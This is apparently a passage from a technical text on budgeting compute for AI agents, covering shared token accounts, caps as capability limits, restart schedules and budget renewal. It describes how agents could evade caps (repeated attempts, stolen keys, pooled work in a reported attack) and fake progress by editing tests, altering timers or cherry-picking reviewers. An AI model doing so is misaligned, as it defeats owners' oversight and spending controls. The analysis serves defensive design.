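A partition works well for running an unverified model beside a trusted one, since it caps both resources before the unverified model starts. It is a poor way to separate the clients of a single large model, because each partition would need its own copy of the weights. Even an 8-billion-weight model at 2 bytes per weight needs 16 GB, more than the 10 GB in the smallest H100 instance. Bali and colleagues describe graphics processors' controls as too coarse for such clients, so they put the isolation in the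 scheduler.

### Budgets for agents that start other agents

Many agent frameworks let an agent start other agents to work on parts of a task. A limit on each agent does not by itself limit the group's total usage, just as Linux's per-process limits do not limit the total usage of a component that keeps starting processes. If every agent may use 1 million tokens and start four more agents, three levels contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 agents, which can use 21 million tokens in total. A fourth level would raise the total to 85 million.

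The children must therefore draw on the parent's budget, as child accounts did in KeyKOS. Suppose a lead agent has 1 million tokens and starts a researcher and a coder, each with a cap of 500,000. The coder starts three testers with caps of 200,000 each. Every token an agent uses counts against its own budget and the budgets of all the agents above it.

| Event | Lead's balance | Coder's balance | Tester's balance |
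|---|---|---|---|
| Lead uses 150,000 | 850,000 | 500,000 | – |
| Researcher uses 300,000 | 550,000 | 500,000 | – |
| Coder uses 100,000 | 450,000 | 400,000 | – |
| Tester 1 uses 200,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Tester 2 uses 150,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Tester 3 uses 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 150,000 |

Tester 3 has 150,000 tokens left under its own cap, but it now has to stop because the coder's balance is zero. With the same caps but separate accounts, the six agents could have used 2.6 million tokens in total.

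The lead still has 50,000 tokens to combine the results, but the researcher is below its cap and could use them first. If the lead had capped the researcher and the coder at 400,000 each, it would have kept 200,000 for itself whatever they did. An agent that combines other agents' work needs such a reserve, since their results may be worthless if it cannot finish.

The account must also track tokens already reserved, as TideSand does for processor cores. If 50,000 tokens remain and ten agents each start a 40,000-token request at the same time, they exceed the limit by 350,000 tokens. To prevent this, the server can deduct each request's input and maximum output before starting it, then return any unused tokens afterwards.

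Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a spending cap that a session can exceed by a limited amount. A session can contain several agents, each in its own thread, that share one dollar budget. The provider checks the total spent before each model request but lets running requests finish, so the overshoot is at most one request per thread. With a cap of $50 and ten threads whose requests cost up to $2 each, the session could cost almost $70. At the cap, the session pauses and keeps its history and sandbox, so the work can continue if somebody later raises the budget.

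These sessions have no caps for individual threads, so one runaway agent can use up the whole group's budget. When a customer schedules repeated runs, Anthropic applies the budget to each run separately, so 100 runs with a $20 budget can cost about $2,000. In Anthropic's agent toolkit, the cap includes spending by agents that other agents start, but Anthropic notes that clearing the conversation restarts the budget. A monthly spending cap on the organisation can limit the total across runs and resets.

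A customer can raise or remove a session's budget by sending an update to the provider, so the agent's sandbox should not contain a key that permits such updates.

### Compute limits as capability limits

Some harmful tasks take many steps, such as searching a large program for a flaw and then working out how to exploit it. If agents need many tokens to succeed at such a task, a token cap might make them fail. Recent tests of security agents partly support this idea.

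*AgentXploit* (2026) tested how well automated systems could find and demonstrate attacks on other AI agents, given those agents' code. The coding agent Codex succeeded in 38.4% of cases, and in 45.8% when its token cap was four times as high. Removing three quarters of the allowance therefore prevented only about a sixth of the successes. AgentXploit, a system built for this task, succeeded in 59.3% of cases, compared with 46.3% for Codex under the same cap, so the way the system organised the work made more difference than quadrupling the tokens.

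*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that success rose with the budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, though the size of the increase varied widely between models. It calculated which completed runs would have succeeded under a lower budget. This method may underestimate a capped agent's success rate, because an agent that knows its budget is small can choose a shorter route.

Raising a model's token limit does not always improve its performance. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit in about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but a substantially larger budget hardly improved its success rate. For such a model, a lower cap would save money without removing much capability.

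A cap works as a safety measure only if the harmful task needs more tokens than the useful work. If an agent needs 2 million tokens to repair a program and 5 million to break into a well-defended network, a cap of 3 million allows the repair and prevents the break-in. If the break-in takes only 200,000, any cap that prevents it also prevents the repair. Many harmful acts need even fewer tokens. An agent can delete a database or send a private key to a stranger with a single command of fewer than a hundred tokens.

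The threshold also changes as models improve. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on BOTS v1, a test in which agents investigate attacks through security records, with roughly a tenth of the tokens used by the DeepSeek runs. That is a defensive task, but nothing suggests that efficiency would help only defenders. A cap based on last year's model may therefore be far too high for this year's.

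A cap on each attempt is weaker than it looks if somebody can keep trying. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A cap that reduces the success rate to 5% per attempt still leaves a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. The chance can be even higher if agents save notes for the next attempt or divide the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had pooled their work in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cap therefore has to apply to the total computation used by all attempts and agents that can contribute to the same result.

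Even a cap on the whole group limits only the computation that the owner measures. An agent with internet access might use a stolen key to call another provider's model, or run a freely available model on a rented server, and the owner's count would not include those tokens. Preventing this requires controlling the agent's network access, credentials and money as well as its token budget.

An owner who relies on a cap to prevent a particular harm should test how often the strongest available agent completes the harmful task within the cap. The agent should get repeated attempts and the best tools an attacker could give it. The owner should repeat the test whenever the model or framework changes.

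## Budgeting tasks that do not divide into fixed units

A quota is easy to set for work that comes in equal pieces. If a plugin takes a tenth of a second of processor time to resize an image, a quota of 100 seconds covers 1,000 images and half that quota covers 500. Finding a bug, training a model or answering a research question is harder to budget. The time needed may be unpredictable, and half-finished work may be useless. The task may also need all its memory at once, and the units that the system counts may differ widely in the resources they use.

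### When nobody knows the length

An agent looking for the cause of a bug may find it in the first file it opens or the five-hundredth, or may never find it because the cause is in another program. No tool can calculate the length of every task in advance, because a tool that could do this for all programs would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

Suppose a checker can always correctly determine whether any program will stop on a given input. A programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes a program's text and checks whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the checker's result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs forever". When Contrary is run on its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's result, so the checker is wrong about Contrary.

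A tool that gave only a safe upper limit is also impossible. If it showed that a program finishes within 10,000 steps or never, the owner could run the program for 10,000 steps to find out which. The tool would then make it possible to determine whether any given program finishes, which no checker can do.

The proof rules out a method that works for every program. It is still possible to work out a bound for many particular programs, as the eBPF verifier does for simple loops. A real computer also has finite memory, so a program that runs long enough without outside input must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But one kibibyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody can wait for the repetition. For most long tasks, the owner has to guess the length or use a method that works without knowing it.

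### When half the work is worth nothing

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent millions of similar items to label, such as product descriptions. The agent has 10 hours, one graphics processor and 5 million tokens, far too few to read every item with a large language model. It therefore has to build a method that needs less computation, such as a small model, and apply that to all the items. When the time or the tokens run out, the benchmark's software ends the run and scores the file of answers, with an uninformative answer in place of each missing one.

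An agent that spends nine hours training a good small model but runs out of time before applying it gets the same score as an agent that did nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.500 on recognising AI-written text, exactly the score of an empty file, and each run cost $11.65 on average. Either it wrote no file in time or its answers were no better than guesses.

A limit set slightly too low can waste the whole budget. If a task needs 10 hours to produce a result and the owner allows 9, the task uses all 9 hours and the owner receives nothing.

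### When everything is needed at once

Some computations follow links through a 20 GB table in an unpredictable order, so the whole table has to be in memory. Two consecutive grants of 10 GB do not help, and neither does 10 GB on each of two machines, unless the program was written to run that way. A quota in gigabyte-hours does not distinguish 20 GB for one hour from 10 GB for two hours, because both count as 20.

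If a task needs 20 GB of memory, the system should grant it all at once or make the task wait. Otherwise, two such tasks could each hold half of a 20 GB supply, and neither could proceed. While a task waits, the system should gradually reserve memory for it, as TenonAgent does for large commands.

Sometimes the programmer can remove the problem. A program can sort 20 GB of data in 10 GB of memory by sorting each half separately, writing both to disk and merging them a little at a time. The job then takes more time and disk space, which are easier to divide.

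### When the counted unit has no fixed cost

A cap on requests is simple to enforce, but one request to a language model may contain 500 tokens and another 500,000, so a cap of 1,000 requests permits anything from 500,000 to 500 million tokens. As with fuel for WebAssembly instructions, the actual limit on resource use is the cap multiplied by the most that a single unit can use, so the owner also has to limit the size of each request.

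An agent's turns vary in the same way, because the model usually has to reread the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, ten turns mean reading 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens. A hundred turns mean reading 5.05 million, about 92 times as many. Caching makes the rereading cheaper, so the real increase in cost is smaller. *TurnCost* (2026) analysed records of coding agents and found that cost rose with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so ten times as many turns cost about 17 times as much. The records exclude agents that reached their turn limit, which are the runs a turn cap is meant to stop.

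Tokens are a poor measure of time once an agent uses tools. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that a larger time budget amounts to a larger token budget for a model working alone, but when the model uses tools, total time also includes how long each tool runs. A 30-token command can start a test suite that runs for an hour.

Money is often the best common unit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, calculate the cost of an agent's run as

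token cost + the sum over all tools of (number of calls × price per call).

A spending limit works for web searches with a fixed price. It does not cover a tool that occupies the owner's own processor for an hour, so the owner also needs a time limit.

### Doubling the budget at each attempt

If a task's length is unknown, the owner can start with a small budget and double it after every failure. Suppose a task needs 9 minutes and has to restart from the beginning after each failure. With limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, the first four attempts fail and the fifth finishes after 9 minutes. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 9 = 24 minutes, or 2.7 times the true length.

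The total is less than three times the true length *T*, provided the first limit is not longer than the task. If the last failed attempt had a limit of *B*, the failed attempts together took less than 2*B*. The task did not finish within *B*, so *B* is less than *T* and the failures took less than 2*T*. The successful attempt adds *T*.

Tripling the limit instead reduces the worst case to 2.5 times the true length, but the last limit may be almost three times what the task needs. This excess matters if the component goes wrong during the last attempt, or if the owner must reserve the whole amount in advance.

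Doubling also works for memory, with less waste. With limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 GB, a computation that needs 20 GB succeeds on the fourth attempt. Each failed attempt releases its memory, so the computation never holds as much as twice the memory it needs, and only the time spent on failed attempts is permanently lost.

A component that never finishes will fail at every limit, so the owner needs to set a maximum. If the maximum is 16 minutes, such a component uses 31 minutes across all attempts. As with TideSand's rollbacks, the owner should not repeat work that has effects outside the sandbox.

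Checkpoints avoid most of the repeated work. If the 9-minute task pauses at 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes and resumes from its saved state each time, it does 9 minutes of work plus four saves and restores. If each save-and-restore pair takes 15 seconds, the total is 10 minutes instead of 24. Checkpoints also preserve partial work when a task reaches its time limit. They do not reduce the memory a task needs, so the 20 GB computation can resume only where 20 GB is free. Resuming also does not help a component stuck in an endless loop, because it restarts inside the loop.

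### Restarting an unlucky run

Some programs make random choices, and an unlucky choice early on can make a run very long. Suppose a run takes either 1 minute or 60, with equal chance. If the owner lets every run finish, the task takes 30.5 minutes on average. If the owner instead restarts any run that hasn't finished after 1 minute, half the attempts succeed, so the task takes two attempts, or 2 minutes, on average. Restarting from the beginning is better here than resuming from a checkpoint, because a checkpoint would keep the unlucky choice.

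For a fixed time limit, the average total is

(average time per attempt, counting stopped attempts) / (probability that an attempt finishes within the limit).

With a limit of 1 minute, the expected total time is 1 / 0.5 = 2 minutes, which is the average time per attempt divided by the chance that an attempt finishes. With a limit of 30 minutes, half the attempts finish in 1 minute and half are stopped at 30, so the expected total is 15.5 / 0.5 = 31 minutes, slightly worse than with no limit. With a limit of 50 seconds, the task never finishes. The owner therefore has to know the likely running times to choose the limit.

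In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule of limits that requires no such knowledge:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The schedule follows every two runs of a given length with one run of twice that length. The first 15 runs consist of eight runs of 1 minute, four of 2 minutes, two of 4 minutes and one of 8 minutes, so each length gets 8 minutes in total. The schedule spends a fair part of its time on runs of about the best length, whatever that length is.

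If the best fixed limit would finish the task in an average of ℓ units, the universal schedule needs at most a constant multiple of ℓ · log ℓ. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also proved that no schedule chosen without knowing the likely running times can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The table compares the average total time for two tasks, with 1 minute as the shortest limit.

| Schedule | Task that always takes 9 minutes | Task that takes 1 or 60 minutes, with equal chance |
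|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9 minutes | 30.5 minutes |
| Stop at 1 minute and restart | Never finishes | 2 minutes |
| Double the limit each time | 24 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Universal schedule | 73 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

The universal schedule wastes computation on a task of fixed but unknown length because it keeps repeating short runs that cannot succeed, so doubling is better there. The universal schedule is better when the length varies randomly between runs.

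The guarantee assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to finish within any given time. A program that makes no random choices takes the same time whenever it runs on the same input. An agent's runs vary, but they may share a cause of delay, such as a package server that is down or a misleading sentence in the task description.

Records from many tasks may not show whether run times vary between runs of the same task or only between different tasks. If half of an owner's tasks always take 1 minute and the other half always take 60, the records contain the same mixture of times as in the example, but restarting after 1 minute would prevent the long tasks from ever finishing. To tell the two cases apart, the owner has to run the same task several times. Even then, the guarantee does not hold for a hostile component, which can deliberately run slowly at any time.

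### Algorithms that always have an answer ready

An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any point and still return a usable answer, which usually improves the longer the algorithm runs. For example, a program that plans a delivery route can start with any valid order of stops and keep swapping two of them whenever the swap shortens the route. If its budget runs out, it returns the shortest route it has found so far. A limit set slightly too low therefore makes the answer a little worse rather than leaving no answer at all.

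Other algorithms, called contract algorithms, need to know their running time in advance. Given 10 minutes, a planner might spend 3 on a rough survey and 7 on the details, and have no usable answer if stopped after 9. In *Composing Real-Time Systems*, Russell and Zilberstein (1991) showed how to build an anytime system from a contract algorithm by running it repeatedly with increasing time limits and keeping the last finished answer.

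With contracts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, the runs end after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes. If somebody stops the system just before minute 31, the best finished answer comes from the 8-minute contract. An owner who knew the deadline could have given the algorithm a contract of almost 31 minutes, nearly four times as long. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) gives the general result that, at any time *t*, doubling has completed a contract of at least *t*/4, and no schedule can guarantee more.

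Two is the best multiplier for contract lengths. If each contract is *r* times as long as the one before, the worst moment to stop is just before a contract ends, when the total time is close to *r*²/(*r* − 1) times the longest finished contract. This factor is 4.5 for *r* = 1.5, 4 for *r* = 2 and 4.5 for *r* = 3. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are the only ones that reach 4, under very mild assumptions. The factor for the restarted task is only 3 because that task ends as soon as it succeeds, while an interruption can come at the worst moment.

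An owner can often ask for anytime behaviour, meaning that the component has a usable answer whenever it is stopped. The agent with millions of items to label could first write a crude answer for every item and then replace the file as its model improves. The supervisor should keep the last complete answer somewhere the component cannot damage it. However, some tasks, such as searching for a lost password, have no useful partial answer.

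### A fixed cap on a research task

A research question combines most of these difficulties. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credit to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

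The money cap had almost no effect on these two runs. One agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40%. One of them declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different framework, that agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, and the cap cut it off with nearly 100 hours remaining. It had used most of the money on trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

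A higher cap would not necessarily have produced better papers. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a short, a medium and a long time, with the long time typically 16 times the short one. The score rose on only 23–25% of tasks and stayed the same on nearly two thirds. Each agent did each task only once per duration, so chance explains some of the changes. More time made a large difference on some tasks, such as a computer-use task on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

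Of the usual policies, only a fixed cap limits the loss no matter what the agent does. But the owner has to choose the cap before learning anything about the run.

### Telling the agent what remains

An agent can plan to finish within its budget only if it is told what the budget is. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited agents to 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes. The researchers included in every result a count of the commands used, because without it the agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

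Liu and colleagues measured the effect of their Budget Tracker on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. After every tool result, the tracker adds a note with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of such questions.

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
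| 10 calls | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 100 calls | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 calls | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |
| 100 calls | Yes | 14.6% | Not given |

With the tracker, an agent limited to 10 searches per question did as well as an agent with a limit of 100 and no tracker, and it cost 31% less. Without the tracker, the agent made only about 14 of its 100 allowed searches per question before it either accepted an answer or got stuck. Across three models and three sets of questions, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Several of these gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, but all nine were positive.

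Knowing the budget helped less in the research experiment. Those agents could check their money, computing credit and remaining time whenever they liked, and often did. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly. Showing an agent its budget helps only if the agent can relate the numbers to the work ahead.

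Agents are poor at forecasting how much of a resource they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them estimate at each step how much more they would need. All five underestimated more often than they overestimated, on all four kinds of task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that most forecasts of time were instead too high, and that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. These results do not contradict each other, because the two experiments used different models and mostly different tasks, but an owner should not set a quota from an agent's own forecast in either unit.

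The budget report an agent receives should use the same unit as the limit the owner cares about. The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives the tokens left and the tokens used by the last step, and asks the agent to predict how many the next step will take. The budget counts the agent's own output but not the replies from its environment, so an agent could fill its conversation with huge tool results and stay within budget while the owner's bill grew.

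Such a report is only a hint, like the countdown in Anthropic's task budgets, and a hostile agent could use it to time its actions.

### Renewing the budget when there is progress

The owner can grant $300 instead of $3,000 at once, and renew the budget only if the work is progressing, so that an unproductive run ends early.

A simple version extends the limit once without requiring evidence. According to *EET* (2026), Gao and Peng first limit a coding agent to the 25th percentile of turns used in earlier runs, then allow one extension to the 50th percentile. If new tasks resemble the old ones, about half would need more turns than the extension allows. *EET* itself uses experience from earlier tasks to decide when to end a run. With GPT-5-mini, it reduced the cost of three coding agents by 19%, 28% and 55%, and all three solved at least as many tasks as before.

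The agent's own judgement is another possible signal. Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs and asked the model at each step whether it could still succeed. Ending a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings do not account for the tokens used to ask at every step. After 60% of the budget was used, the models still rated more than 70% of the runs that would fail as feasible.

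These results justify ending a run when the agent gives up, at a small risk of losing a run that would have succeeded. An agent's prediction of success is not enough reason to renew its budget, because an overconfident or dishonest agent would also predict success.

### Evidence without progress

The main objection to renewal is that an unverified component may learn to produce evidence of progress without making progress. This can happen even if the component is not malicious, because developers train agents on tasks with measurable goals, and a renewal rule adds another.

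The fact that an agent is still busy is the weakest evidence for renewing its budget. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 runs in which they asked GPT-6 Astra to work for a set time. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then slept. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. An owner who renewed the budget of any agent still running at the end of its allowance would have done so in all 88 runs.

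The research agents show how hard the problem is even without deception. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results in their papers. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and revised their drafts many times, so a rule that renewed their budget based on either count would have kept renewing it. But they had given up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, and they responded to criticism mostly by adding qualifications. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a paper in fifteen rounds. One of three outside AI reviewing tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

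| Evidence | How it can appear without progress | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Time or tokens used | The agent sleeps or repeats old work | None |
| Number of experiments or drafts | The agent runs trivial experiments or changes the wording | The owner names in advance the experiment that would settle the question |
| Passing tests | The agent edits the tests or writes code that fits only them | Tests that the agent can neither see nor change |
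| A faster program | The agent alters the timer or skips part of the work | The owner times the program and checks its output |
| A favourable review | The agent asks several reviewers and reports the kindest | The owner chooses the reviewer and the number of attempts |

The best evidence is hard to produce but easy to check, such as a proof that a proof-checking program accepts. Research rarely produces evidence this clear, so an AI reviewer may be the only affordable judge. The reviewer in this experiment rejected two papers that the experts also rejected, but this does not show whether it would have recognised a good paper.

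Because any check can fail, the owner also needs a cap on total spending. The table compares three ways to spend at most $3,000. It assumes, for illustration, that a review mistakes a stalled run for a productive one 20% of the time and a productive run for a stalled one 5% of the time.

| Policy | Average cost of a run that stalls at once | Cost if the agent fools every review | Chance that a productive run gets all $3,000 |
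|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 at once | $3,000 | $3,000 | 100% |
| Ten grants of $300 | $375 | $3,000 | 63% |
| Total raised to $600, $1,200, $2,400 and $3,000 | $395 | $3,000 | 81% |

Adding reviews below the same ceiling does not increase the possible loss, because an agent that fools every review can use no more than it could under the fixed cap. However, reviews end some productive runs too early. Doubling the total at each renewal is better than equal grants here, because it needs four reviews instead of nine and wastes only slightly more when a run stalls. Fewer reviews also give the agent less information about hidden tests, since it learns at each renewal whether its last version passed.

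The 5% may be optimistic for research, where a good project can go for days without a visible result. A strict rule would favour safe questions with quick answers, and these agents already abandoned ambitious questions too soon. The owner can reduce this bias by making the first grant large enough for one serious experiment and accepting a well-supported negative result as progress.

Renewal reviews also cannot show how an agent used its whole grant. A hostile agent could do enough honest work to pass each review and use the remaining resources for something else. The evidence of its work would be genuine, so only the resource ceiling and the restrictions on what the agent can access would limit the harm.
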